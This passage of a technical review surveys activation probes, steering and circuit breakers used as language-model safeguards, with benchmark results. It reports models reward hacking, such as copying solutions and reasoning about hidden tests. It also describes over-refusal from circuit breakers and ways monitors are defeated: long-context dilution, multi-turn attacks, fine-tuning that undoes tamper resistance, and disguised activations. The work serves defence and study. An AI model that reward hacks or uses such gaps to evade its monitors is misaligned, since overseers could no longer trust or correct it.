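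The probe therefore reduced the cascade's compute by a factor of about eight. The remaining factor of about five came from newer models, more efficient software and the move to a cascade, all of which would also benefit a system that reads only text.

The eightfold saving still matters in practice. Anthropic's original classifiers added 23% to the compute needed to run the model. The production system uses 3.5% as much compute as that generation of safeguards, which would put its overhead below 1% if the two figures are comparable.

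In a cascade, the second classifier checks only what the probe escalates, so it cannot catch violations that the probe misses. If the probe escalates 95% of violations and the second classifier catches 95% of those, the system catches about 90%. Developers therefore set the probe's threshold low and accept many unnecessary escalations, which use some computation but do not interrupt the user.

Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with the text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe with the Haiku classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging two text classifiers. This agrees with the earlier finding in *Activation Monitoring* that probes and text classifiers make different errors. These results are some of the best evidence that activations add something to a competent text monitor, especially since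 Anthropic trained the probe and the text classifiers on examples of the same policy.

### Harmful requests in very long prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes monitor only the user's input, not the model's answer. Cybersecurity experts wrote and labelled many of the examples, including "hard negatives", which are harmless requests that look like attacks. One example is a question about how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017.

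Training probes only on short prompts saves a great deal of computation, but users can give Gemini up to about a million tokens. Kramár and colleagues tested such probes on harmful requests hidden in whole repositories of computer code. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of these attacks. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token in the average, missed 88%.

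This follows from how a weighted average works. Suppose a harmful request takes up 20 tokens, each with a weight of 150, while every other token has a weight of 1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the request receives 75% of the total weight. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it receives only 0.3%, so the average almost entirely reflects the surrounding code.

Taking the highest score instead of an average avoids this dilution. Kramár and colleagues' version, MultiMax, scores every token in several ways, keeps the highest score for each, and adds these up. But a longer prompt contains more harmless tokens that might score highly by chance. One MultiMax probe missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

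Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise that computes an attention-weighted average within every window of 10 consecutive tokens and keeps the highest. A harmful request is then averaged only with nearby tokens, however long the prompt is, and an isolated high score has less influence. Anthropic's average over 16 tokens has much the same effect.

The table shows the share of attacks that each monitor missed. The probes' thresholds kept false alarms on ordinary short prompts to about 1% or less.

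| Monitor | Short attacks | Long-context attacks | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 14% | 99% | 63% |
| Attention probe | 10% | 88% | 36% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9% | 1% | 29% |
| Attention within 10-token windows | 9% | 3% | 26% |
| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve | 10% | 5% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor | 9% | 6% | 14% |

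Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but cost 22 times as much. The activations for a million-token prompt take up so much memory that they have to move in and out of the processors during training. The new designs did almost as well when trained only on short prompts.

AlphaEvolve is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs, starting from the attention probe, and independently arrived at designs that take a maximum over tokens. The choice of design mattered much more than the random starting point for training. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 starting points, and picking the best one by validation score typically gained less than a tenth as much as switching from the linear probe to the best design.

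Multi-turn attacks were harder to detect. In these, the user starts with innocent questions and reveals the harmful purpose over several messages, so each 10-token window may look harmless on its own. Because of this narrow window, the selected probe missed about twice as many of these attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. A probe that uses more of the conversation at once might do better.

In the full results from Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest overall error, at 2.04%, compared with 2.64% for the selected probe. This measure weights each type of error by how much it matters in deployment. They write in one place that a probe outperformed every language model, but the uncertainty is large, so it is safer to call the two comparable. The probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

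The researchers also tested a cascade with two thresholds. The probe accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the higher one, and Gemini Flash classifies the rest. In Anthropic's cascade, by contrast, the text classifier also contributes to the verdict on the most suspicious exchanges. A probe combined with Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars again overlapped.

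Kramár and colleagues also mention work by Oldfield and colleagues that builds a cascade entirely from probes, each more complex than the last. This would save the compute needed to run a language model as a monitor, but lose the different view that a text monitor provides.

Google now uses probes informed by this work in the version of Gemini that the public uses.

### A policy written as a graph of questions

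Reflection AI, which develops the language model Beam, has tried to turn policy into labels more systematically. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Iris Cyber Probe, which monitors Beam when it works as an agent. An agent's session, or trace, can include dozens of requests, explanations and commands, of which only a few may be harmful.

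A language model first divides each trace into chunks that each cover one request, action or explanation. For each chunk, a judge, also a language model, then works through a fixed graph of questions about the cyber policy. If an answer is uncertain, the judge goes through more specific questions or follows both branches. The chunk gets a label only if all its possible outcomes agree.

Suppose a graph's questions are, in order, whether a technique is purely defensive, whether it is purely offensive, and whether the user has a malicious purpose. Scanning a network for open ports is neither purely defensive nor purely offensive. If the conversation does not reveal why the user wants the scan, the last question cannot be answered. Its branches end in different labels, "harmful" and "harmless", so the chunk stays unlabelled. The probe still processes the chunk as context, but training does not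 penalise any score the probe gives there.

The graph is the closest thing in this method to a rule that people can read and dispute. The deployed probe learns to reproduce the graph's verdicts instead of running through the graph itself. Its training data is 1,041,072 labelled chunks, about 234,000 of them harmful, from 52,387 conversations. To change one question, Reflection AI would have to rerun the judge on every chunk the question affects and then retrain the small probe, which would probably be easier.

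### A probe with a memory

The Iris probe reads one layer of Beam, where each activation has 5,120 numbers. It compresses these to 64 features and passes them to a recurrent network called a minGRU, which keeps a memory of 128 numbers. The probe has 349,697 parameters, of which about 328,000 do the compression.

After each token, the network updates every number in its memory:

h_t = (1 − g_t) × h_(t−1) + g_t × c_t

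Here the network computes both the candidate value c_t and g_t, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token. The memory barely changes when g_t is close to 0, and c_t replaces the old value when g_t is close to 1. An exponential moving average uses the same formula with a constant g, whereas the recurrent network can learn to keep an important detail, such as the fact that a server belongs to somebody else, through thousands of tokens of routine work.

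Alfano and colleagues compared the probe with a version without memory and with three general-purpose language models acting as text monitors. Each text monitor received the cyber policy in its prompt and made one call per chunk. The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it would flag at most 5%, or at most 1%, of harmless traces in a validation set.

| Monitor | Harmful chunks caught at 5% | Harmful chunks caught at 1% | Harmful traces caught at 5% |
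|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe | 93.1% | 65.0% | 94.1% |
| Probe without memory | 83.3% | 50.3% | 92.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7% | 27.7% | 92.6% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 60.6% | 36.8% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.0% | 13.9% | 85.8% |

The headline comparison is 93.1% for Iris against 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large open model. At the looser setting, the two monitors caught almost the same share of harmful traces, but Iris found more of the harmful parts within each trace, especially in Beam's own actions. It caught 92.4% of chunks in which Beam gave harmful assistance, while Kimi K3 caught 67.5%. Iris also flagged more harmless chunks at this setting, which accounts for some of the difference.

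The result does not show that Beam's activations contain evidence missing from the text, because the labels come from a language model that reads the text. That judge makes several calls for each chunk, whereas the text monitors made one, so the probe can outperform them by learning to reproduce the judge's more careful labels. The probe was also trained on a million labels, while the text monitors had only a prompt. A text classifier trained on the same labels, like Anthropic's, would be a stronger baseline.

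The test also leaves out chunks on which the judge reached no clear verdict. In cybersecurity, these are probably the ambiguous cases, such as the port scan, where a monitor is most likely to make mistakes. Recall over everything a human reviewer would call harmful could therefore be lower than 93.1%.

More training data still helped at a million chunks, with no clear sign of levelling off. Probes with and without memory performed about equally at 10,000 chunks, and memory helped only when there was more data. At the 5% setting, Iris caught 97.8% of harmful traces from Reflection AI's synthetic attacks but 92.5% of those from real deployments. On a separate set of single requests with no surrounding session, the three language models did better than the probe when few false alarms were acceptable. A company that wants to screen isolated questions may therefore be better off with a text monitor.

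According to Alfano and colleagues, OpenAI's *Training activation classifiers for safety and alignment* (November 2026) describes probes with a different kind of memory, attention with a decay. An attention probe stores only a running weighted total and the sum of the weights, so it can process each new token without reprocessing earlier ones. The decay gives distant tokens less weight, which should limit the dilution seen in Google DeepMind's tests. Alfano and colleagues tested a related design rather than OpenAI's own system. Their design ranked harmful chunks above harmless ones less reliably than Iris did.

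### Why labels for small parts locate harm better

OpenAI trains its probes on one label per conversation turn, and Google DeepMind uses one label per prompt. To test how much finer labels help, Alfano and colleagues trained otherwise identical recurrent probes with either one label per chunk or one label per trace. An invented session shows what each probe would learn from.

| Chunk | Chunk label | Trace label |
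|---|---|---|
| User asks for a list of the billing servers | Harmless | Harmful |
| User asks the agent to destroy the billing records | Harmful | Harmful |
| Agent refuses | Harmless | Harmful |
| User asks for a summary of a meeting | Harmless | Harmful |

Under the trace label, the softmax-weighted loss on a harmful session is nearly zero once the probe gives a confident high score at any single point. If many harmful sessions begin with a list of servers, the probe can learn to score the list highly. It will then often classify the session correctly while locating the harm in the wrong place. Chunk labels penalise this shortcut because they mark the list and the refusal as "harmless" even inside a harmful session.

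The results fit this explanation. The scores are AUROC measured only over false positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At one training setting, chunk labels raised the score from 0.64 to 0.90 for requests and from 0.61 to 0.86 for the agent's assistance. Trace labels were slightly better for judging whole traces, scoring 0.958 against 0.947. The same pattern held at two other settings.

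Which labels to use therefore depends on the enforcement action. A verdict on the whole session may be enough to decide whether to review an account. To block one command and let the agent continue, the system has to identify which part is harmful. The score also has to fall again after a refusal, or the system would keep interrupting an agent that is already behaving properly.

At the 5% setting, Iris's first flag fell within the first harmful chunk in 1,586 of 2,828 harmful traces. It came later in 795 and earlier in 279, and Iris raised no flag in the other 168. Iris also flagged 21% of the chunks labelled harmless in harmful traces. When the researchers inspected these flagged chunks by hand, many appeared to contain harm that the judge had missed, so labelling errors may explain part of that rate.

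### The cost of running a probe on a large model

Khatri's measurements on a laptop did not show how much a probe would slow down a large model on a busy server. Alfano and colleagues tested Iris with Beam running on four high-end graphics processors. The server held back each token until its score arrived, so no output could reach the user unchecked.

With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing one of the four processors, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Adding a fifth processor for the probe cut the loss of output to 0.6%, but output per processor was then about 20% lower than without the probe. On a server this size, sharing a processor seems better unless the extra tenth of a second of waiting matters.

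A probe therefore adds more time than its arithmetic alone would suggest, because the system must also move activations between processors and wait for scores. Goodfire described a similar system in October 2026, in *Training and deploying production cyber monitors on Kimi K3*, but Alfano and colleagues note that Goodfire did not release the integration openly. Reflection AI has published instructions for adding its probe to two common serving programs.

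### Monitoring the model's own misconduct

Developers use these probes to look for users who misuse a model. They also want to know when a model breaks the rules on its own. A common example is reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task as intended, for instance by copying the answers to a test.

Activations could be particularly useful here because a model may produce the same correct program whether it worked out the solution or copied it from memory against instructions. The model's reasoning might show which it did, but only if the model writes that down.

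Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that need far less preparation than Iris. They use a difference-of-means direction from simple synthetic code examples. They caught cases that chain-of-thought monitors missed, and they generalized well beyond the kind of data used to build them.

To find out what the direction represents, Goodfire looked for the internet texts that activated it most strongly. One was about computer makers who design processors to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. Another was about an AI system that cheated at converting aerial photographs into maps by hiding information in the images. These texts are good evidence that the direction represents gaming a measure, not just some quirk of the code examples.

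However, the direction is also strongly active when a model only reads about cheating. This may rarely matter in coding tasks, but it could cause many false alarms in general conversation.

Goodfire ran three open models on three agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts. Examples include copying remembered solutions and reasoning about hidden tests, as well as more blatant cheating. With rates this high, a probe could be useful during training even if it made quite a few mistakes. Developers could pause a suspicious run, or find and repair the tasks that reward cheating, before the model learns from them.

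*Probing the misaligned thinking process of language models* (Zhou, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) uses closer supervision. As Alfano and colleagues describe it, a linear probe with no memory learns to recognise indicators of misalignment from annotated passages in which individual tokens are labelled. Token labels locate the problem even more precisely than chunk labels, but someone must decide exactly where a bad line of thought begins and ends. That may be clear for a harmful command, but when a plan develops gradually, two annotators could reasonably choose different sentences.

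OpenAI uses activation probes to look for misconduct among its own agents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system whose first layer is the probes, followed by a language model that reviews activity, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and a human response. The later layers can examine what happened in far more detail than a probe can. Anthropic and Google DeepMind use similar cascades with fewer layers against misuse.

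### Giving the probe its policy as a prompt

All these probes have a fixed policy. One way to make them more flexible is prompted probing, which Tillman and Mossing tested alongside their sparse autoencoder probes. This method adds a description of the monitoring task to the text, such as a question about whether the text contains harassment, and a linear probe reads the model's activations on the combined input. The prompt presumably leads the model to compute something close to the answer, which the probe can then detect more easily.

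Asking the model to state its verdict was a reasonable baseline, but probes could do substantially better with enough training data. Tillman and Mossing recommend prompted probing when there is spare computing power, because it needs fewer labelled examples and works well on new kinds of text. When computing power is limited, they recommend probes on sparse autoencoder features.

Prompted probes require extra computation, which is a serious drawback for live monitoring. An ordinary probe uses activations that the model produces anyway, but a prompted probe also makes the model process a prompt. If a server asked a 100-token question after every 500 tokens of output, the model would have to process 20% more tokens, even if the server reused everything it had already computed for the conversation.

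Prompted probing also makes the policy only partly editable. The probe's weights come from examples labelled under one version of the policy, with one version of the prompt. A company could add a sentence about hacking competitions to the prompt, but with the old weights, the change might have no effect or an unexpected one. The company would still have to test the probe and perhaps retrain it.

Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* are language models that take another model's activations as input and answer free-form questions about them in words. In one test, an oracle identified the secret word in a guessing game from the activations of a model trained never to say it. A company could ask an oracle about a new policy without training anything. But each answer requires running a full language model, so an oracle's compute use is closer to a text monitor's than to a probe's.

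Alfano and colleagues hope to build probes that let users specify what to detect without training a new probe for each policy. They call this an open research direction because the probe would have to remain accurate while using little compute. These aims conflict. A network with 350,000 parameters is fast partly because it never has to interpret a policy, and it is far too small to interpret an arbitrary paragraph of English. A larger model would have to translate the paragraph into weights or features that the small network could use.

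Until someone manages this, a cascade offers part of the same flexibility. A company could use a broad probe for cyberattacks as the first stage and a text monitor as the second, with the exception for hacking competitions written into the monitor's prompt. This works for exceptions but not for new prohibitions, because the probe would not escalate a kind of harm it was not trained to detect. The text monitor would also have to make the final decision alone. Under Anthropic's formula, a probe logit of 4 and a classifier logit of −2 combine to 1.3, so a high probe score could still outweigh the exception.

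## Circuit breakers and steering: changing the internal state instead of reporting it

A probe that detects phishing outputs a score without changing the model's internal state, and the surrounding software then stops the answer, alerts someone or does nothing. A company could instead change the internal state, either by altering the activations while the model runs, which is called steering, or by training the model in advance so that the harmful state no longer arises. Circuit breakers are the best-known example of such training.

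Changing a model's internal state could turn a harmful answer into an acceptable one, which a monitor that only halts the model cannot do. But it also makes mistakes harder to notice, because wrong steering may just give the user a worse answer, whereas a wrong probe leaves a score and a flagged exchange that someone can look up.

### Reading a direction, then adding it

Representation engineering finds directions in a model's activations that represent concepts, then reads or changes the activations along those directions. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) set out the basic methods in *Representation Engineering*. To find a direction for honesty, they record a model's activations under paired prompts that differ in honesty, subtract one activation in each pair from the other, and take the direction along which these differences vary most. Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough. The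 dot product of this direction with a new activation gives a score, as with any linear probe.

The same direction can then change the activation. If R is the original activation, v the direction and R′ the result, the two simplest operations are

addition or subtraction: R′ = R ± v

projection: R′ = R − (R·v / ‖v‖²) v

Adding v to the activation strengthens the concept, subtracting v weakens it, and projection removes the part of the activation along v. The phishing probe in the worked example had the direction (2, −1, 0), and the table shows how each operation changes its scores.

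| Activation | Original score | Score after subtraction | Score after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| New token that the probe flagged (1.5, 0.5, 2) | 2.5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| Average harmless token (0, 2, 1) | −2 | −7 | 0 |

Subtraction lowers every token's score by 5, even when the token was already harmless. Projection gives every token the same score, so it erases the difference between phishing and harmless text along this direction.

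Recent work usually adds a setting for strength. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, use

h′ = h + α n̄ v

Here v has length one, n̄ adjusts for differences in scale between layers, and α sets the strength of the change. The method applies the change at one layer, to every token of the prompt and the answer.

A fixed direction pushes the model's activations the same way whatever the user asks. Zou and colleagues got stronger effects by running each input twice, under opposite instructions, and steering with the difference between the two activations. This takes extra computation for every answer, so they also trained small additions to the model's weights that reproduce the effect. Engineers can merge these into the model, which then runs without extra computation. Their methods raised accuracy by 18.1 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a set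 of questions that invite common misconceptions. They also warned that a direction good for reading a concept may not be good for controlling it.

### If this state, then that change

Steering becomes a rule when it depends on a condition. CAST steers the model towards refusal only when the prompt matches a chosen topic. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a system that steers the model towards constructive alternatives instead of flat refusals. A gate turns steering on or off based on the activation at the last token of the conversation. It turned steering on for 93.0% of harmful prompts from two standard collections, and for 89.5% when a harmless question on the same subject and the model's answer came first.

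A gate's false positives can also damage ordinary answers. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports tests on Llama-3.3-70B of a method that steered towards honesty whenever a token's activation fell on the wrong side of a boundary. In this model, the activations of neutral tokens fell on the wrong side too, so the method kept steering text that needed no correction, and the model's score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, dropped by 16 points. The same method did little harm when steering towards compassion, and another method kept the score within about 3 points of the original for both traits.

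Conditional steering can also satisfy a limit on a score without preventing the behavior the limit is meant to stop. A server that projects out the phishing direction at every token can guarantee that the score at that layer never exceeds the threshold, without interrupting the model. But later layers may recover the same information from other parts of the activation, and the model may write the phishing email anyway. Because the server set the score itself, a low score is not evidence that steering worked, and the operator needs another check, such as a text monitor.

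### Detection without correction

Rozenfeld and colleagues describe steering as well established and ready to use unchanged with GAVEL's rules. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026), a study of hallucination, in which models state false information as fact, gives some reason to doubt this. Roy, Misra and colleagues tested seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters on 500 trivia questions and trained probes to predict from the activations whether each answer would be correct.

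For each model, they took the difference between the average activations for wrong and right answers. They added or subtracted this difference just before the model wrote its first answer token, at the layer where the probe had worked best. They tried three strengths each way, which made 42 combinations of model and setting. None turned a wrong answer into a right one. Trying another layer and other ways of sampling the answer made no difference.

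Roy and colleagues suggest that the direction may accompany hallucination without causing it, or that steering one token at one layer may be too crude. A simpler possibility is that many of the models did not know the answers. The smallest got only 13% of the questions right, and steering towards truth cannot supply a name that a model never learned. TruthfulQA may be easier to improve by steering because the multiple-choice version includes the correct answer among the options, and the model has to choose it over a popular mistake.

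The probes in this study were also weak. Their best AUROCs ranged from 0.58 to 0.73, and in the five largest models, the probability the model assigned to its own answer predicted errors better. The Google DeepMind probe for harmful intent reached 0.999. The result is therefore poor evidence that steering would fail against phishing, but it does mean a company has to test detection and steering separately. If a probe detects likely hallucinations and steering cannot fix them, the system can still make the model decline to answer or look the fact up. A probe has an advantage here because it can give its score before the model writes anything.

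### What else steering changes

Ong and colleagues provide the most thorough measurements of steering's side effects. They built steering directions for 67 behaviours, such as conciseness, thoroughness and refusal, in each of three open models. An independent language model then scored the steered answers from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. This required about 128,000 answers per model.

Steering reliably changed the intended behaviour for 52 of the 67 directions in two of the models and 47 in the third. Each working direction also had 22 to 33 side effects on average, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, so the side effects do not come from disturbing the model in general.

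Many of these effects reflect a single trade-off between long, helpful answers and short ones. Security features may have fewer side effects. In the smallest model, steering the detection of harmful intent affected 9 other behaviours, compared with 36 for steering initiative.

Engineers often check whether a steering direction points the same way as the direction for refusal, assuming that unrelated directions are safe. Ong and colleagues found that this check did not predict the effect on refusal. Such comparisons cannot work in general, because the similarity between two directions is symmetric, while side effects often differ depending on which behaviour is steered. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Their forecasting method, which estimates how a change spreads through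 later layers, correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of the cases it flagged, which is accurate enough to help decide what to test first but not to replace testing.

Standard ability tests can miss these problems. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering typically changed scores on two knowledge tests by less than 5%, yet jailbreaks succeeded more often. A company that steered its model to be more agreeable and then tested only its knowledge could weaken its safeguards without noticing.

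### How circuit breakers work

Steering needs software that changes activations every time the model runs. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) build the change into the model's weights instead. Ordinary refusal training teaches a model to decline, but the ability to write the harmful answer remains, and an attacker who gets past the refusal can use it. Circuit breakers aim to disrupt the harmful answer itself. The training has five steps:

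1. Collect a set of harmful texts and a set of ordinary ones. The ordinary set includes normal conversations, harmless questions that sound dangerous and, for models that already refuse, examples of proper refusals.
2. Keep a frozen copy of the original model, and add a small number of trainable weights to a second copy.
3. Run each harmful text through both copies and penalise the second if its activations still point the same way as the original's.
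4. Run each ordinary text through both copies and penalise any difference between their activations.
5. Adjust the new weights to reduce both penalties, and repeat.

The penalty on harmful text is the rerouting loss:

L_reroute = ReLU(cos(r_old, r_new))

The cosine is 1 when two activations point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Suppose the original activation for a phishing token is (3, 1, 0). If the new copy produces (3, 0, 1), the cosine is 0.9 and the loss is high. If it produces (−1, 3, 2), the cosine and the loss are both 0. The ReLU keeps the loss from falling below zero, so lowering the cosine further would not reduce the loss.

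The penalty on ordinary text is the retain loss:

L_retain = ‖r_old − r_new‖

The total is a weighted sum of the two. At first all the weight is on rerouting, and it shifts gradually until both count equally. Training a model with seven or eight billion parameters took 150 steps and about 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

If a model already refuses harmful requests, including those requests in the harmful training set might trigger its refusal state. Training would then disrupt refusal instead of the states that produce harmful answers. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests from many of the examples, leaving only the harmful answers.

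### The original results

The researchers tested two small open models with plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack. On average, circuit breakers cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama 3. Scores on general ability tests fell by less than 1%. When the researchers forced an agent to begin a harmful tool call, circuit breakers cut the share of requests it complied with from 82% to 14%, and it remained as good at ordinary tool use.

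Circuit breakers made both models refuse more ordinary requests. On 500 such requests from real users, the refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3. Llama 3's increase is one more refusal in every 25 requests, which is a lot for a product that millions of people use.

Zou and colleagues also compared circuit breakers with probes, in one of the few direct tests of changing a model's internal state against reporting it. They trained the probes on the same data as the circuit breakers and set the probes' thresholds so that both approaches refused about the same share of ordinary requests. The table gives the average share of harmful requests that succeeded across five settings.

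| Safeguard | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training alone | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| With a linear probe | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| With a small neural-network probe | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| With circuit breakers | 11.2% | 3.1% |

Circuit breakers did best, but the probes provided most of the same protection. The attacks did not target the probes, which favours them in this comparison. But each probe read only a single layer and flagged an answer if any token scored too high. Anthropic's later probe reads every layer and averages over neighbouring tokens, so the gap might be smaller today.

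### What later tests found

*Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Simko et al., 2025) confirms that circuit breakers preserve ordinary ability. The public version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers scored 75.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same as the original model.

The resistance of circuit breakers to attack is harder to measure. In one test, attackers optimised the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. One automated judge counted 90% of these attacks as successful, while another counted 29%. Simko and colleagues think the first judge relied too much on the opening words of the responses. A model with circuit breakers may begin "Sure, here is how" and then lapse into nonsense, which is roughly the intended effect. Any attack success rate for circuit breakers therefore depends heavily on whether the judge assesses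 the whole response.

*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) reports a much worse result for circuit breakers, which kept Llama 3 safe only 65% of the time on 100 prompts optimised to cause harmful answers. Zou and colleagues had reported that the same type of attack succeeded 2.5% of the time. It is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the safeguard, because the two tests used different judges and *From Detection to Refusal* describes circuit breakers as moving harmful inputs towards a fixed refusal direction, which the original rerouting loss does not do.

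Models trained by nominally the same method also differ greatly. In *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the public Llama 3 version with one they trained themselves and with their own method, RepBend. XSTest and WildJailbreak contain harmless prompts that sound harmful.

| Version of Llama 3 | Attacks that succeeded | XSTest prompts answered | WildJailbreak prompts answered | Average ability score |
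|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.0% | 85.1% | 92.0% | 67.1 |
| Public circuit breakers | 8.0% | 85.8% | 52.4% | 66.5 |
| Retrained circuit breakers | 8.6% | 84.4% | 89.2% | 66.6 |
| RepBend | 3.1% | 84.1% | 89.2% | 65.9 |

The public version does well on XSTest but refuses almost half of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, probably because its developers included XSTest in their ordinary training set, so the model had already learned not to refuse those prompts. *X-Boundary* (2025) gives an example of such errors, in which earlier defences refused to answer whether there is an effective programme to teach children about the dangers of molestation.

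Even retraining from the official recipe does not reproduce the public model. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that the public version scored 0.76 points above the original Llama 3 on MT-Bench, a conversation test with a ten-point scale, while the retrained version scored 0.18 points below the original. The cause is unknown.

### RepBend and its successor

RepBend uses differences between activations, much as steering does, but as a training loss. If v_s is the change that training makes to a safe text's activation and v_u is the change to an unsafe one's, the method minimises

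L = ½‖v_s‖ − α‖v_u‖ − β cos(A_u) + γ KL

The first term keeps safe activations where they were, and the second pushes unsafe ones away. The third makes the activations for unsafe requests (A_u) resemble one another, so the model refuses consistently instead of producing random text. The last keeps the model's predictions on safe text close to those of the original model.

In one demonstration, Yousefpour and colleagues asked for an email that would trick someone into clicking a link. The original Llama 3 wrote it, and the RepBend version refused. When the researchers forced the RepBend version to begin its answer with the email's subject line, it continued with random words.

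The rerouting loss stops at zero, but the second term lets the RepBend loss keep falling indefinitely, because an activation can always move further away. Simko and colleagues point out that developers therefore have to stop training at the right moment. When they tested the public RepBend model, it scored 49% on GSM8K, down from 75% for the original model. On a version of TruthfulQA in which the model writes its own answers, the score fell from 46% to 2%.

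This is hard to reconcile with the small loss of ability in the RepBend paper. That paper averages eight tests, including GSM8K, so a 26-point fall on GSM8K would by itself lower the average by 3.3 points, yet the average fell by only 1.2. Scores on the other tests could have risen enough to offset the loss, but more likely the two teams tested different versions or asked the questions differently.

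Simko and colleagues propose a loss that stops moving harmful activations once they are far enough from their old positions, relative to their distance from one another. They also train against simulated attacks on the activations. Their method cut the success rate of the prompt-optimisation attack from 29% to 5%, according to the stricter of the two judges, with almost no loss of ability. Its effect also carried over to translated and oddly capitalised text better than that of circuit breakers, scoring 0.80 against 0.63 on a scale where 1 means that training moved the altered text's activations as far as the original's.

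All these methods work only if changing the activations prevents the output. *Training with Honeypots* (2026), which builds on circuit breakers, warns that a model may learn to shift or disguise its harmful activations while remaining almost as likely to write the harmful text. Probes have the same limitation, because an acceptable score on the activations does not guarantee that the model meets the policy. Developers can check for this problem only by testing what the model writes.

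### Whether a trained-in safeguard is a policy

Unlike a rule, a circuit breaker has no condition that someone can inspect and no action that leaves a record. The model's weights contain no statement that phishing is forbidden, and the server has no log entry to show that the safeguard acted. To change the policy, the company needs new training examples, as it would for a probe, but it then has to retrain the model itself.

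Circuit breakers also apply equally to everyone. A company can switch off a probe for vetted security testers because the probe is separate from the model. A circuit breaker is trained into the model, so the company would have to run a second version without it to exempt those testers.

Mistakes are also harder to appeal. Simko and colleagues warn that a model may become incoherent if it misclassifies a harmless request as harmful. A nurse who asks which dose of a drug is lethal, in order to avoid it, might get garbled text with no sign that a safeguard caused it.

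The training data is the closest thing to a written policy, because someone had to decide which texts were harmful and which were ordinary. A reviewer can read those texts and object to some of them. But the data does not fully determine how the model will behave, as the differences between the public and retrained versions show. A regulator would have to test the finished model to learn what the safeguard does.

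The missing log entry is the easiest problem to fix. Zou and colleagues found that activations change abruptly when a circuit breaker takes effect, in one case before the model had written a word of its own. If a probe detected this change, the system could log it, stop the garbled text and tell the user why. Engineers would have to train the probe on the modified model, because circuit breakers are designed to move the activations that an older probe relies on. If the probe later failed, the circuit breaker would still work.

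This independence is the main argument for building a safeguard into the weights. Anderson's second demand was that the system always invoke the monitor, and a trained-in safeguard meets it more easily than a probe does. The safeguard has no separate program that could crash, time out or skip tokens, and methods that speed up the model cannot bypass it. When a company publishes a model for anyone to download, it also can't make people run a probe, but every copy starts out with the circuit breaker built in.

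The safeguard does not meet Anderson's first requirement, that it be tamper-proof, because anyone who has the weights can train them further. Yousefpour and colleagues found that a RepBend model relearned harmful content when they trained it on unsafe data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred training steps or fewer can consistently undo existing tamper-resistance methods.

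O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent the harmful state by removing texts about dangerous biology before training the model. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The resulting models, with 6.9 billion parameters, resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material and lost no unrelated abilities. However, they could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt. Circuit breakers complemented the filtering by helping with this, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

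Filtering suits policies about specialised knowledge, since a developer can find and remove that knowledge. It would do little against phishing, because a model that can write a bank's genuine password-reset email already has almost all the knowledge needed to write a fake one.

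## The cost of false alarms

A monitor can judge almost every exchange correctly and still raise mostly false alarms. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 1999. Attacks are a tiny share of network activity, so even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Axelsson concluded that the false positive rate limits a detector's usefulness more than recall does. Ignoring the target's rarity is called the base-rate fallacy.

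Suppose that one in 100,000 exchanges with a language model is harmful, and that a monitor catches 93% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless ones. Out of ten million exchanges, 100 would be harmful, and the monitor would catch 93 of them. It would also flag about 5,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless exchanges.

share of alarms that are real = 93 / (93 + 5,000) ≈ 1.8%

Perfect recall would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 2.0%. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 108,000 exchanges.

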